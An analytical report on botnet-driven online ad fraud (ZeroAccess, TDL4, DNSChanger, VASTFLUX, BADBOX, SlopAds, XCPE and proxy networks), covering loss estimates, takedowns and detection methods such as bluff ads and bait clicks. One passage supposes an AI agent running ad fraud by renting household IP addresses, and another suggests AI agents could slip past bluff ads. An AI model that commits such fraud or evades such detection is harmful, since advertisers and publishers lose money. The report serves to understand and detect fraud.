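Kindsight's click count is 140 times the academics' estimate, and its price per click is about a sixteenth of theirs. Kindsight counted about a million computers taking part in the click fraud, which implies about 140 clicks a day from each, compared with roughly one a day on the academics' estimate. The auto-clicking module was capable of clicking that often, but many of its clicks may have gone to obscure networks that paid very little, or to ads for which nobody was billed. Kindsight's McNamee, in remarks carried by the security website Vulners, called the $900,000 "attempted" fraud. The academics' figure is better evidence of what advertisers lost, because its price per click came from a company that was billing for the clicks.

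### The white flag

The fraud resumed overnight, but by the next morning the operators' new servers were down again, according to Krebs on Security (2013). The operators then distributed modules that stopped all clicking and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". Two weeks after filing its civil case, Microsoft announced that the criminals appeared to have abandoned the botnet. It had already asked the court to close the case so that law enforcement could continue investigating, as its lawyer Boscovich explained in *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*.

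IT Pro reported that researchers at the security company Damballa thought 62% of the botnet's infrastructure was still usable after the disruption and its income was largely unaffected. The click records don't support the claim about income, at least for the hours before the new module appeared. But Damballa was right that much of the botnet had survived, because the disruption had left the peer-to-peer network intact. On 21 March 2014 the operators used that network to send out a new version of Serpent that no longer hijacked searches and only clicked automatically. It was still doing so that August.

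Pearce and colleagues ran 56 infected machines in a contained environment and captured each new module as it arrived, so they knew within hours what the operators had released. They never learned why the operators surrendered or why they came back.

### TDL4: from name lookups to $346 million

The click records covered nine days, but Chen, Kintis and colleagues set out to measure several years of another botnet, TDL4, in *Financial Lower Bounds of Online Advertising Abuse* (2016), without help from an advertising network. They used the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. To connect to a command server by name, an infected computer first has to look the name up. A large American internet provider had kept daily totals of such lookups since the start of 2011.

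The operators kept changing TDL4's domain names, so the researchers first had to identify them. They started with 296 known names, found the computers that had looked them up, and examined what else those computers looked up on the same days. This produced 838 more candidates, only three of which were mistakes. For the money estimate, they kept 765 names whose registration details matched those of known TDL4 names.

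A lookup total does not reveal how much fraud followed. For that they needed records from sinkholes like the FBI's in the 3ve case. Two security companies had taken over some of TDL4's names, and between August 2012 and May 2013 their sinkholes recorded both the lookups and the connections that came after them. The sinkholes sent back empty replies, so these connections produced no fraud. The researchers defined a conversion rate:

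ζ = y/x

Here x is the number of lookups and y is the number of connections in which infected computers requested ads or reported on their activity. If 10 lookups led to 50 connections, ζ would be 5. Once they knew ζ, the researchers could estimate the fraud behind lookups from years when nobody was recording the connections:

loss = lookups × ζ × 0.9913 × (5 ÷ 1,000) × CPM

The provider's customers had made 1.2 billion lookups, and the researchers used a figure of 27.62 connections per lookup. Of the connections to the sinkhole, 99.13% were requests for ads. The researchers assumed five ads per request, the fewest in any recorded traffic, although some replies contained as many as 50. This gives about 164 billion impressions and a loss of at least $346 million, or $340,000 a day over 1,018 days. These totals cover only the provider's customers, who made up less than 15% of the botnet.

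Chen and colleagues do not state the CPM (cost per thousand impressions) they used, but their other numbers imply about $2.11. That is plausible, since Methbot's operators received a CPM of $3.50 for video on spoofed sites and ANA found an average of $3.55 in the open market in 2025.

Their assumption that advertisers paid for every impression is harder to accept. The researchers argue that defences against fake impressions were poor before late 2013, but they asked several advertising companies how much they had blocked and got no useful answer. They suggest that losses would be significant even if only 30% of the fake traffic had escaped detection, which would put the total at $104 million.

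The conversion rate of 27.62 connections per lookup is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues call it the mean for the provider but don't explain what they averaged. If they averaged the rates of individual days or machines, a few with hardly any lookups could have raised the mean. For this provider's customers, the sinkholes recorded 28.8 million lookups and 155.8 million connections, or 5.4 connections per lookup. This ratio seems more appropriate for converting total lookups into total connections, and using it cuts the estimate by four fifths.

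| Connections per lookup | Impressions paid for | Total loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.62 (published) | all | $346 million | $340,000 |
| 27.62 | 30% | $104 million | $102,000 |
| 5.4 | all | $68 million | $67,000 |
| 5.4 | 30% | $20 million | $20,000 |

The sinkholes could also have distorted the rate. A computer that gets an empty reply may try again sooner than one that has received ads to load, which would make ζ too high. Other choices lower the table's figures, which leave out at least 85% of the botnet and assume the minimum number of ads. If machines elsewhere earned as much, even the $20 million would become at least $135 million worldwide. But the calculation also assumes that every ad was paid for, which could make the estimate too high, so the $346 million is not a true lower bound.

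The operators' income is even less certain. The technology chief of a large buying platform told the researchers that the people at the bottom of the chain typically got 7% of what advertisers spent, which would be $24 million of the $346 million. The servers cost between $44,000 and $260,000 over four years. Even on the table's lowest estimate, 7% would be $1.4 million, so TDL4 was probably profitable.

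### DNSChanger: four million computers, $14 million

Both researchers and prosecutors studied DNSChanger. Its malware changed one setting on a computer, the address of its DNS server, so that a criminal's server answered the computer's lookups and could send it to the wrong place. *Estonian Cybercriminal Sentenced For Infecting 4 Million Computers In 100 Countries*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes two ways the gang made money from this. In click hijacking, a person who clicked a search result for Apple's iTunes site arrived at an unrelated business that claimed to sell Apple software. In advertisement replacement, a person reading *The Wall Street Journal*'s home page saw an ad for "Fashion Girl LA" instead of one for American Express.

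In both methods, the clicks and views came from real people, as they did with Serpent. The gang, six Estonians and a Russian, ran companies that posed as networks of publishers, and advertising brokers paid these companies for the clicks and views. The malware also blocked antivirus and operating system updates, which kept the computers infected.

Between 2007 and October 2011 the gang took in more than $14 million, or roughly $8,000 to $10,000 a day and about $3.50 for each of the four million computers. This total is disputed. Cluley reports in *Over 4 million infected PCs in 100 countries* that prosecutors claimed $24.2 million during proceedings in Estonia, where a court found the men's guilt not proven.

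Trend Micro, a security company that helped the FBI, told SecurityWeek that it had known since 2006 who was probably responsible for the operation, but Estonian police did not arrest the six Estonians until November 2011. According to TechSpot, the criminal investigation began only about two years before the arrests, after NASA found the malware on more than 100 of its computers. All six later pleaded guilty in New York, and the leader, Vladimir Tsastsin, received more than seven years in prison in 2016. The Russian, Andrey Taame, was still at large.

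US-CERT's *DNSChanger Malware* (2012), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, says that the gang also distributed TDL4. If so, other people must have been making money from TDL4 too, because Chen and colleagues' estimate of its daily takings peaked on 7 January 2012, two months after the arrests, and its command servers stayed active until October 2013.

If the FBI had switched off the gang's servers after the arrests, every computer that relied on them would have been unable to find websites by name. A court therefore allowed a nonprofit company, Internet Systems Consortium, to run legitimate servers at the same addresses. Its founder, Paul Vixie, installed them in New York during the night of the raid. In CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012), he writes that about half a million computers depended on them. The prosecutors' figure of four million included every computer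 infected over several years.

The court order gave the victims four months to repair their machines. Many would have had to reinstall Windows, and the malware had also changed the settings on some people's home routers. Hundreds of thousands of computers still depended on the servers in March 2012, so the court extended the order until 9 July. Lemos reported that nearly 300,000 still did just before the shutdown. Vixie thought most owners had seen so many security warnings that they ignored this one. Their computers still worked, and they had lost no money that they could see.

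### Following clicks but not payments

Researchers can track a botnet's fraud hour by hour, even if the police never identify its operators. For ZeroAccess and TDL4, however, they had no operator's accounts to check their estimates against. Prosecutors in the DNSChanger case could document what the gang received, but only for men whose companies they had traced, and only years after the money began to arrive.

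More traffic data would not have solved this problem. Pearce and colleagues wrote a program that imitated an infected computer, requested ads from Serpent's server and followed the links to the advertisers' pages. Some clicks passed through 13 domains. The researchers could see each domain, but not what one company paid the next. Their partner gave them complete payment records for the 54 sellers, but these did not show how much resellers further down had kept or how much reached the botnet's operators. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, told Lemos that the system was "sort of beautifully designed in a way to launder identity and provenance".

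Resellers also mixed ZeroAccess's clicks with genuine ones, which is the main reason 2,000 suspicious sellers yielded only 54 clear cases. Some did it to hide where the clicks came from, and others because they bought from many suppliers. Pearce and colleagues doubted that a search engine could solve this by demanding that its partners identify their sources, since everyone in the chain earns more when the fake clicks get through. They suggested disrupting botnets more often and on a smaller scale, so that traffic from sellers who depended on the botnets would dip at a known time.

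## Security companies' reports: infected phones and television boxes

Most of the fraud in the court records and academic studies came from Windows computers and rented servers. The largest known operations of the 2020s used phones and cheap boxes that connect televisions to the internet. Courts have established little about these operations, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell fraud detection. The most prolific is HUMAN Security, which exposed Methbot under its former name, White Ops. These companies see far more traffic than any court or university, but they attract customers by finding big frauds, and they usually measure fraud in bid requests rather than money.

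### Why televisions attract fraud

Television ads fetch high prices, and fake viewers are harder to spot on a television than on a web page. A web page can run code that records how a visitor behaves, so Methbot's programmers spent about a year improving the bot's simulated mouse movements. A television has no mouse, and a real viewer may not touch the remote control for an hour. The code that advertisers use to check web visits also often doesn't work in television apps.

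Many streaming services use server-side ad insertion, in which a server splices the ads into the programme before the video reaches the television. The server requests the ads, reports that they played, and supplies the television's internet address and model. Because buyers expect these reports to come from a server, a fraudster can use his own server to report views on televisions that never received the ad.

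Smart pricing also offers less protection for television ads. Search engines could discount ZeroAccess's clicks because the people behind them seldom bought anything. Hardly anyone buys a car through a television, so it is much harder for a car maker to tell whether the views it paid for led to sales.

Phones have some of the same weaknesses. An app can load ads while the phone's owner is doing something else, and an ad buyer may be able to identify the app only by the name in the bid request. The industry extended ads.txt to apps, as app-ads.txt, but buyers still have to check the file.

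### VASTFLUX: dozens of videos behind one banner

VASTFLUX worked without infecting phones. Its operators bought ordinary banner slots in apps and hid JavaScript in the banners they supplied. When a banner loaded, the code fetched instructions from a command server and requested video ads in the names of other, more valuable apps. According to MediaPost's *HUMAN Shuts Down Operation Accounting For 12B Fraudulent Ad Requests Daily*, the code stacked dozens of videos on top of one another, all invisible to the user, and registered a view for each.

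This could be very profitable. Suppose the operators paid $1 per thousand banners and received $3.50 per thousand video views, as Methbot's group did. One banner would cost them a tenth of a cent. If it hid 24 videos and advertisers paid for all of them, it would bring in 8.4 cents. If advertisers paid for just one, it would still bring in three and a half times what it cost.

At its peak, VASTFLUX made 12 billion ad requests in one day, according to HUMAN Security's *The Vastflux Takedown*. It spoofed more than 1,700 apps and targeted over 120 publishers. HUMAN also reports that the targeted apps showed ads on 11 million phones and tablets. This figure is not the size of a botnet, since the owners had nothing to remove from their devices.

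HUMAN found the operation while investigating odd traffic from one popular app. It began blocking VASTFLUX in June 2022 and described it publicly in January 2023. HUMAN calls this a private takedown, meaning that it worked with other companies and not the police. Blocking worked well because the operators had to keep buying new ad slots, and they had no other way onto phones once the advertising platforms refused their banners.

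### BADBOX: infected before sale

BADBOX was much harder to remove because it was built into the device's firmware, the software that a factory reset leaves in place. It was a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the device. Researchers found it in early 2023, already installed on a T95 television box bought from Amazon, according to Faisal (2026) in *BADBOX 3.0 Returns as the Biggest Ad Fraud Operation Ever Disclosed*. HUMAN observed it on more than 74,000 devices, all running the free, open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without submitting their products to Google's security tests.

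In December 2024 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told large internet providers to redirect BADBOX traffic to a sinkhole, which cut off up to 30,000 German devices from the botnet's operators. The devices remained infected, and the order had no effect in other countries.

HUMAN Security disclosed a successor, BADBOX 2.0, in March 2025. According to the company's report *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation*, BADBOX 2.0 had spread to phones, tablets, digital projectors and car entertainment systems. Some devices arrived with the backdoor installed, some downloaded it when first switched on, and others picked it up from apps in unofficial stores. HUMAN, Google and other companies disrupted part of the operation. Because the safest remedy was to throw the box away, the FBI could do little more for owners than issue a public warning, which it did in June. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN, FBI, and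 Partners Take Action Against BADBOX 2.0* (2025) describes the warning as consumer education.

HUMAN first estimated that BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than a million devices. By that summer, the usual estimate was more than 10 million. Some of the increase may be real growth, but investigators had also had more time to find infected devices.

One of its methods, the "evil twin", got around the authorised-seller files that would have stopped most of 3ve's sales. The operators published a harmless decoy app in an official store and put a second app with the same identity on infected devices. The second app loaded hidden ads, and its bid requests seemed to come from the app in the store. A buyer who checked would find a real app whose owner had authorised the sale. AdMonsters' *Inside BADBOX 2.0* says the first BADBOX also used evil twins. For BADBOX 2.0, HUMAN Security's page about its investigators,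 *Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team*, reports 24 decoys and a peak of 750 million bid requests a day.

### The groups in Google's complaint

In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed defendants, whom it believed to be in China, in a federal court in New York. Its complaint describes four groups that shared servers and did business with one another. The first ran the command servers and domains. The second developed the backdoor and got it onto devices before sale. The third made the evil twin apps. The fourth ran simple game websites, which hidden browsers on the infected devices opened to load ads.

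These are allegations against people Google could not name. If the allegations are true, BADBOX 2.0 was organised differently from Methbot, where one man's company rented the servers, wrote the software and collected the money. A group that knows how to get malware into a factory doesn't need to understand advertising, because it can let other groups use the infected devices. Closing the game websites would then end one group's income but leave the other groups in business.

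Google investigated the fraud and was also one of the companies that had been paying for the fake views. According to the complaint, the defendants collected the money through publisher accounts they opened with Google's advertising network. Google said it had closed thousands of these accounts.

### SlopAds: fraud only for selected users

The operators of SlopAds got their apps into Google's official store, where a security researcher could download and test them. In September 2025, HUMAN reported 224 of these apps, with 38 million downloads and up to 2.3 billion bid requests a day.

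Advertisers use attribution services to find out which ad led someone to install an app, and the SlopAds operators used one to sort their users. If someone had found the app by browsing the store, it behaved as promised, so a researcher who downloaded it directly would have seen a normal app. If someone had arrived by clicking one of the operators' own ads, the app downloaded four images with pieces of code hidden in them and assembled the pieces into a fraud module. It then opened hidden browser windows and loaded ads on the operators' websites.

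3ve's malware had looked for signs of an analyst's computer before doing anything. The SlopAds operators instead treated anyone who had not come through their ads as a possible analyst. They also mixed the fraud with the traffic of genuine users of the same apps. Google removed the apps after HUMAN reported them.

### Household connections for rent

Botnet operators can make money from an infected television box by renting out its internet connection as a residential proxy, as well as from ads. Some customers rent these connections for legitimate reasons, such as checking how a site looks in another country. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) also lists account takeovers, advertising fraud and mass copying of web content for AI projects among the main uses.

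On 2 July 2026 Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, a proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. The FBI seized hundreds of domains and said that NetNut was behind a botnet called Popa. The News International's *Google disrupts proxy network used by hackers for malware operations* (2026) reports that more than 2 million televisions and streaming devices were hijacked. Not all of them came infected from the factory. Qurium, a Swedish digital security nonprofit, installed a number of Android streaming apps in a controlled environment. Its report, *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests*, says that dozens of such apps contained Popa's proxy software, though their users thought they were getting a video player.

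One household connection can serve many frauds on the same day. A thief might use it to test stolen card numbers while somebody else uses it to generate fake ad views, and neither has to pay the full cost of infecting the box. If advertisers stopped paying for fake views, the botnet's owner could still make money by renting out the connections. Fraudsters who have no botnet can rent them too, so an AI agent running an ad fraud could rent household IP addresses by the gigabyte instead of infecting devices itself.

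NetNut was a large supplier, but there were many others. In *symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem*, the American network company Lumen counts nearly 20 million internet addresses a day across more than 30 groups of malicious proxies. If each of NetNut's devices had one address, NetNut would account for about a tenth of that total. Lumen also says that these networks recover quickly after a disruption.

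Criminals can hijack the proxy services themselves. In January 2026 Synthient, a startup that tracks the proxy trade, described how the Kimwolf botnet had infected millions of television boxes almost overnight by exploiting a flaw in proxy services. The flaw let Kimwolf's operators reach other devices on a box owner's home network. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed it, and Kimwolf broke up into much smaller botnets.

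### XCPE: the manufacturer as landlord

On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accuses the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, of building and operating the backdoor itself. Videostrong then sold access to other criminals and loaded their software onto the boxes. Rijo's *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) says that both ad-fraud and proxy groups paid for access.

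Videostrong's boxes downloaded the malware when the owner first switched them on, after any of the compatibility and security tests that Google requires Android manufacturers to pass. The usual advice to buyers, to choose a certified device, would not have guarded against this. Google says it has closed that gap, and it has cut its ties with Videostrong. Investigators found the same malware in karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care.

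Google's report also named proxy companies, including NetNut and Honeygain, whose software the infected boxes routinely downloaded. Honeygain's owner, the Lithuanian company Oxylabs, had just raised $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion. It did not answer Krebs on Security's questions. Finding a company's software on an infected box does not prove that the company knew how it got there. But if a proxy company pays partners for each device they bring in, some partners will be tempted to add devices without asking the owners.

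Google expected the action to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, because Videostrong's customers used the same servers to control boxes they had infected in other ways. The effect may not last, because a group with several ways to infect devices can set up new servers and start again.

### BADBOX 3.0 and what the takedowns had missed

HUMAN published its report on BADBOX 3.0 on 18 November 2026. At its peak, the operation generated about 40 billion bid requests a day, more than three times as many as VASTFLUX. Two weeks earlier, HUMAN had taken part in the XCPE action, which removed several of BADBOX 3.0's command domains.

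The boxes played video ads in a hidden window while posing as well-known streaming apps. According to ThreatRoundup (2026), a security news site, the operators also faked server-side ad insertion and requested ads that no device played.

Earlier takedowns left the operators much that they could reuse. BADBOX 2.0 had supplied a proxy network called IpMoYu, which HUMAN and its partners exposed in 2025. HUMAN believes that the same network now operates as PXYEDGE, under a domain registered in March 2026. PXYEDGE advertises about 200,000 devices and is one of eleven proxy networks that the new boxes joined. The supply of infected devices also continued. HUMAN linked BADBOX 3.0 to TXCZ, another Chinese electronics manufacturer, partly because the fraud software checked for settings specific to TXCZ's products before it ran.

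The operators had also prepared for the next takedown. Zorz (2026) explains in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that they kept their fraud modules on a public code-sharing site, with copies on a second such site and on their own server. They also ran a relay to the main site so that the modules could still be downloaded on networks that blocked it. Antivirus programs recognised almost none of the newer modules.

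The operators took much less care over the disguise than over the distribution. The fake apps did not appear in the authorised-seller files of the apps they impersonated, where those files existed, so any buyer who checked could have refused them. For one impersonated app, 80% of the American requests came from known residential proxy addresses. Nearly all the requests for one family of apps came from a few cheap device models, whereas requests from ordinary televisions come from many models. Nine years after the industry introduced ads.txt, operators could still send billions of requests a day that failed its basic test. The number of requests does not show how many buyers were still failing to check, because sending a request costs almost nothing.

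HUMAN says it has disrupted BADBOX 3.0 and expects the operators to adapt. In these reports, "disruption" usually means that companies blocked traffic, took over domains and removed apps, and seldom that anyone was arrested. Police caught Zhukov and Ovsyannikov in countries willing to extradite them, but Google could not name the people it sued over BADBOX 2.0.

### What 40 billion requests are worth

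The press called BADBOX 3.0 the largest ad fraud ever disclosed. HUMAN Security's press release, *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0* (2026), makes the narrower claim that it is the largest by bid volume, and the ranking changes when other measures are used.

| Operation | Made public | Peak bid requests a day | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ve | November 2018 | at least 3 billion | over 1 million internet addresses |
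| VASTFLUX | January 2023 | 12 billion | 11 million devices, not infected |
| BADBOX 2.0 | March 2025 | 750 million | over 1 million devices, later over 10 million |
| SlopAds | September 2025 | 2.3 billion | 38 million app downloads |
| BADBOX 3.0 | November 2026 | 40 billion | no count published |

BADBOX 3.0 sent more than 50 times as many requests as BADBOX 2.0, but that doesn't mean it had more devices or made more money. If it ran on 10 million boxes, each would have sent 4,000 requests a day, or one every 22 seconds. A box could do that, especially if the operators offered the same ad slot through several exchanges at once. The faked server reports would have raised the total further without any box playing an ad.

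The method that White Ops used for Methbot gives an absurd result here. If advertisers had bought every request at ANA's average television price of $16.91 per thousand, they would have spent $676 million a day, or about $247 billion a year, far more than the world spends on such advertising. Methbot's control panel provides a better conversion rate, because it showed $56,000 of revenue from 442 million bid requests, or about 13 cents per thousand. At that rate, the operators of BADBOX 3.0 would have received about $5 million on their best day. Filters have improved since 2016, and if they stopped nine in ten of the sales that Methbot would have made, the estimate drops to $500,000. Television ads cost more than Methbot's did, which would raise it. The true figure could easily lie outside the range of $500,000 to $5 million.

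The security company Bitsight counted about 38,000 television boxes in a similar network that were still contacting an expired domain of a company called Fengwo Group. It estimated that ad fraud on these boxes brought in close to $50,000 a day, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in July. Bitsight called the estimate highly conservative, and it excludes income from renting out the boxes' connections.

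The estimate comes to about $1.30 per box per day. 3ve's documented revenue was only about 8 cents a day for each of the 700,000 computers in the Kovter botnet, though those records covered just one branch of the fraud. At the $3.50 per thousand ads that Methbot's group received, a box would need to show about 375 paid ads a day to earn $1.30, or one every four minutes around the clock. It would need fewer at television prices. The boxes could show that many, but Bitsight counted boxes, not payments, so the estimate depends on how many of those ads somebody bought. Extending the same rate to all 1.3 million XCPE boxes, which would give $1.7 million a day, would be a mistake without evidence that every box ran ad fraud software and that buyers paid for so many additional views.

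Proxy income could matter just as much. Access to one botnet cost $2.73 per gigabyte. At that price, a box would match Bitsight's figure with sales of about half a gigabyte a day, roughly what an hour of low-quality video uses. The botnet's owner would receive only part of the retail price, and nobody outside the trade knows how much of a typical box's capacity is sold.

Detection companies' reports are much stronger on the traffic itself. HUMAN calculated that BADBOX 3.0 made up more than 4% of all the television ad traffic it observed, which implies that it observed somewhat under a trillion requests a day. Outsiders cannot repeat that measurement, and HUMAN's customers may not be typical of the market. But a single exchange sees only the requests that reach it, which is why one large exchange could find almost no trace of Methbot in its logs. A company that sees traffic from many exchanges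 can notice that almost all of one streaming app's audience connects through rented household connections, and it can tell its customers to stop buying the app's ad space that day, without knowing who the operators are.

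## Tests of whether fake traffic gets noticed

HUMAN's figure of 4% for BADBOX 3.0's share of television ad traffic counts only the requests that HUMAN recognised as fake. To measure how much a detector missed, testers must either know in advance which traffic is fake, for instance by sending the bots themselves, or deliberately change one thing and observe the effect. In such tests by advertisers, academics and security companies, detectors caught between 3% and 99% of fake visitors, depending on the bots, the detector and who ran the test.

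### eBay stops advertising its own name

Someone who searches for "eBay shoes" will usually find eBay among the free results, but eBay also used to pay for an ad above them. For several weeks in spring 2012, it switched off the ads on searches containing its name, and traffic to its site hardly changed. People who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link instead. eBay later dropped these ads for good, which saved it more than $50 million a year.

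The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis made the experiment public in March 2013. Rao and Simonov (2018) then used records from the search engine Bing to find out how other companies reacted (*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*).

eBay's wasted money had nothing to do with fraud, since real people had clicked the ads. But the ads had looked like a bargain, with many clicks at a low price. Rao and Simonov cite a finding that such an ad, when no competitor is advertising, raises the chance of a click through to the company by 1.4 percentage points. A naive reading of the click figures would put it at 40 points. The ads are worth more to a company whose competitors also bid on its name, because a competitor in the top slot takes about 18% of the clicks.

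Only 11% of the companies in eBay's position stopped advertising on their own names after the news. Companies didn't start running more tests either, although they could pause an ad just by changing its settings. Of the 395 companies with few competing ads, 72% already had the data to estimate their advertising's effect, because they had changed it sharply enough at some point. Companies whose ads had almost no effect were as likely to keep buying them as companies whose ads worked.

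### Uber switches off $100 million

In 2017 activists kept finding Uber's ads on Breitbart, a right-wing news site that Uber had told its advertising networks to avoid. Kevin Frisch, who ran this part of Uber's marketing, couldn't tell which network was responsible, so he turned off 10% of the $150 million a year that Uber spent on finding new riders. *The digital advertising rip-off* (Crouth, 2021) reports that the number of sign-ups didn't fall. Frisch looked further into the data and eventually turned off about $100 million of this spending. *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* (Birmingham) quotes him as saying that app installs still barely changed.

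Frisch said that Uber paid only when a new user took a first ride, so bots could not have earned the money by posing as customers. He accused the networks of claiming credit for real customers who would have come anyway. A measurement company credits each install to the last ad click before it. A network that reported huge numbers of fake clicks, a practice called click flooding, would have received credit whenever one of them happened to be the last click before a real install.

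Some of the figures were clearly impossible, such as the 20,000 installs credited to an app with 1,000 users a month. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes Uber's complaint against five networks, which cites a flashlight app whose 54,735 daily users had supposedly clicked Uber's ads 55,430 times. The complaint also says that when Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017, installs not credited to any ad rose by almost exactly the number the networks had been claiming.

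Either fraud or honest advertising that persuaded nobody would produce that match. eBay's visitors similarly moved from the paid link to the free one. Uber's switch-off therefore shows how much money it wasted, but the evidence that networks cheated comes from the impossible click counts. Uber also had no comparison group, and it made the change during a boycott campaign, when installs were probably atypical.

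News reports often give $100 million as the amount of the fraud. The sums in the lawsuits are smaller and count different things:

| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $100 million a year | Spending that Frisch recalled turning off |
| $82.5 million | Uber's payments to its agency, Fetch, from 2015 to March 2017 |
| $70 million | Payments to five networks, through Fetch, between 2015 and 2017 |
| $17 million | Uber's claim against Phunware, another network that Fetch hired |
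| $6 million | Phunware's settlement with Uber |

Parker reported the $82.5 million from court documents and says that Uber sought about half of it in damages. Fetch's total is about $37 million a year, so if Frisch remembered the $100 million correctly, most of it must have gone elsewhere. The payments to the five networks and the Phunware claim add up to more than Fetch's total, which suggests that the figures are rough or cover different periods. Crouth's article mistakenly gives the $70 million as $70 billion.

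No court ruled on how much of this was fraud before the settlement. Fetch disputed the claims. The Register's *Fetch calls Uber's bluff* (2018) reports that Fetch said Uber had withdrawn its federal suit because it knew the case was weak. Uber dropped its case against Fetch altogether in late 2018. Benzinga's *Phunware In 8-K Discloses On Oct. 9, Co. Entered Settlement Agreement* (2020) reports that Phunware agreed in October 2020 to pay $4.5 million and that its insurer paid the other $1.5 million. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), says it confirmed from evidence in the case that click flooding had generated most of the installs Phunware claimed.

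### Why buyers don't miss the customers they never had

Suppose a shop makes 10,000 sales a week, give or take 500, and an advertising campaign seen entirely by real people adds 100. If half of the viewers are bots, the campaign adds only 50. The owner won't notice the missing 50, because weekly sales vary by far more than that.

The advertiser would have trouble noticing if every viewer were a bot. By the usual statistical standard, he would need about 200 weeks with the campaign and 200 weeks without it to tell 100 extra sales from none. A large company can get an answer sooner by switching off its ads in some regions and leaving them on in others. Without such a test, it has no reliable figure for what real viewers are worth to compare with the fake ones. Bots increase the numbers it sees every day, such as views and clicks.

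Smart pricing gives buyers of search ads some protection, but Uber had to go through its own records to find the fraud. Frisch told the story on the Marketing Today podcast episode *Historic Ad Fraud at Uber with Kevin Frisch*, and said that a company relying on summary reports doesn't catch this kind of fraud.

Buyers also find it hard to check where an ad appeared. An ad usually loads in a frame inside the web page, and browsers' security rules often stop code in the frame from reading the page around it. Kline, Cahn and Barford (2022) explain in *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising* that the buyer then has to rely on what a string of intermediaries passed along. The three researchers worked with comScore, which measures audiences, and tried to catch false locations by matching publishers' records against advertisers', but they got too many false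 alarms.

comScore could do better because it also had measuring software on 2 million home computers, which showed what pages people had really opened. With its help, Kline and colleagues searched 31 billion ad impressions from March 2018 and found five separate schemes that disguised cheap slots as expensive ones. An ordinary advertiser has no such panel.

### Who gains from not looking

A marketing manager who tests his company's ads may discover that he has wasted money for years, and may then lose part of his budget. Rao and Simonov suggest this is one reason so few companies followed eBay. They think a chief financial officer would have a clearer interest in the truth, and could check for competing ads with a few searches and order the company's ads turned off.

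Agencies and advertising networks usually earn more when their clients buy more. Eric Seufert, who edits the trade publication Mobile Dev Memo, told AdExchanger that networks could improve their traffic very quickly once a client complained about fraud, which suggested to him that they had known about it. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that two Phunware employees investigated in 2016 and found most of the installs fraudulent. Uber also alleged that when one of them told the chief executive it was time to stop, he replied that this "would be professional suicide".

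Advertisers may tolerate fraud because it makes advertising look cheap. If half the audience is fake but the price is also halved, each real viewer costs the advertiser the same as before. Publishers with real audiences suffer because they have to compete with the lower price. Augustine Fou, an independent fraud researcher, told AdExchanger that advertisers were partly to blame because they demanded more installs than there were people to make them.

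Sellers of fraud detection gain when the problem looks large, and so do some other companies. Seufert thought Google and Facebook gained the most, because advertisers who stopped trusting small networks moved their budgets to those two companies.

### Ads that no customer would click

An advertising network can test a website for fake clicks by sending it an ad that hardly anyone would want to click. *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) proposed these "bluff ads", whose text or pictures have nothing to do with the visitor's interests. A few people will click them out of curiosity, but Wang and colleagues explain that if a site's visitors click bluff ads often, the site is probably sending fake clicks.

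Advertisers can run the test too. *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, by Dave, Guha and Zhang, aimed to let them estimate fake clicks without having to trust the networks. Slides by Guha (2013) show that the researchers bought ads from ten networks and combined bluff ads with a waiting page, which made visitors wait or click again before reaching the advertiser's site. Most people put up with a short wait, but many bots don't get past the page.

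In a simplified example, an ordinary ad gets 1,000 clicks, and 640 of the visitors get past the waiting page. On a bluff ad, where nearly every click is fake, only 40% get past it. If 90% of genuine visitors do, then 480 of the ordinary ad's clicks came from people and 520 from bots, because 90% of 480 plus 40% of 520 is 640. This lets the advertiser estimate how many of the campaign's clicks were fake, but not identify which ones.

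Bluff ads catch software that clicks without understanding what it clicks, which an AI agent might not do.

### Bait clicks

Some malicious software tracks when a device's owner clicks on ads and copies the timing so that its own clicks look natural. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) uses this copying to detect the software. The advertising network sends a small program along with an ad, and the program makes three or four clicks at set intervals. The network ignores these bait clicks, but if the same timing appears again later, software on the device has probably copied it.

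To test the idea, the researchers recorded 217 million ad clicks on a university's network between 2015 and 2017. They replayed some of these clicks on laboratory machines infected with almost 10,000 malicious programs and apps. Any additional clicks had to come from the malware, so the researchers knew which ones were fake. The table gives the share of fake clicks they caught on Google's and Microsoft's advertising networks.

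| Fake clicks per device per day | Caught with one week of data | Caught with 12 weeks of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 51% to 66% | 89% to 91% |
| 5 to 15 | 75% to 79% | about 92% |
| More than 15 | about 93% | 95% to 97% |

Patient fraudsters are harder to catch, but an ad network that keeps three months of records still finds nine tenths of their clicks. The 95% detection rate in Nagaraja and Shah's summary applies only to the heaviest fraud.

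The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates. Its detailed results show 20 to 40 false alarms per million genuine clicks with 12 weeks of data, its summary gives a maximum of 30, and its discussion gives 40 to 70. Any of these rates would be very low. With one week of data and few fake clicks per device, the rate rises to 510–600 per million.

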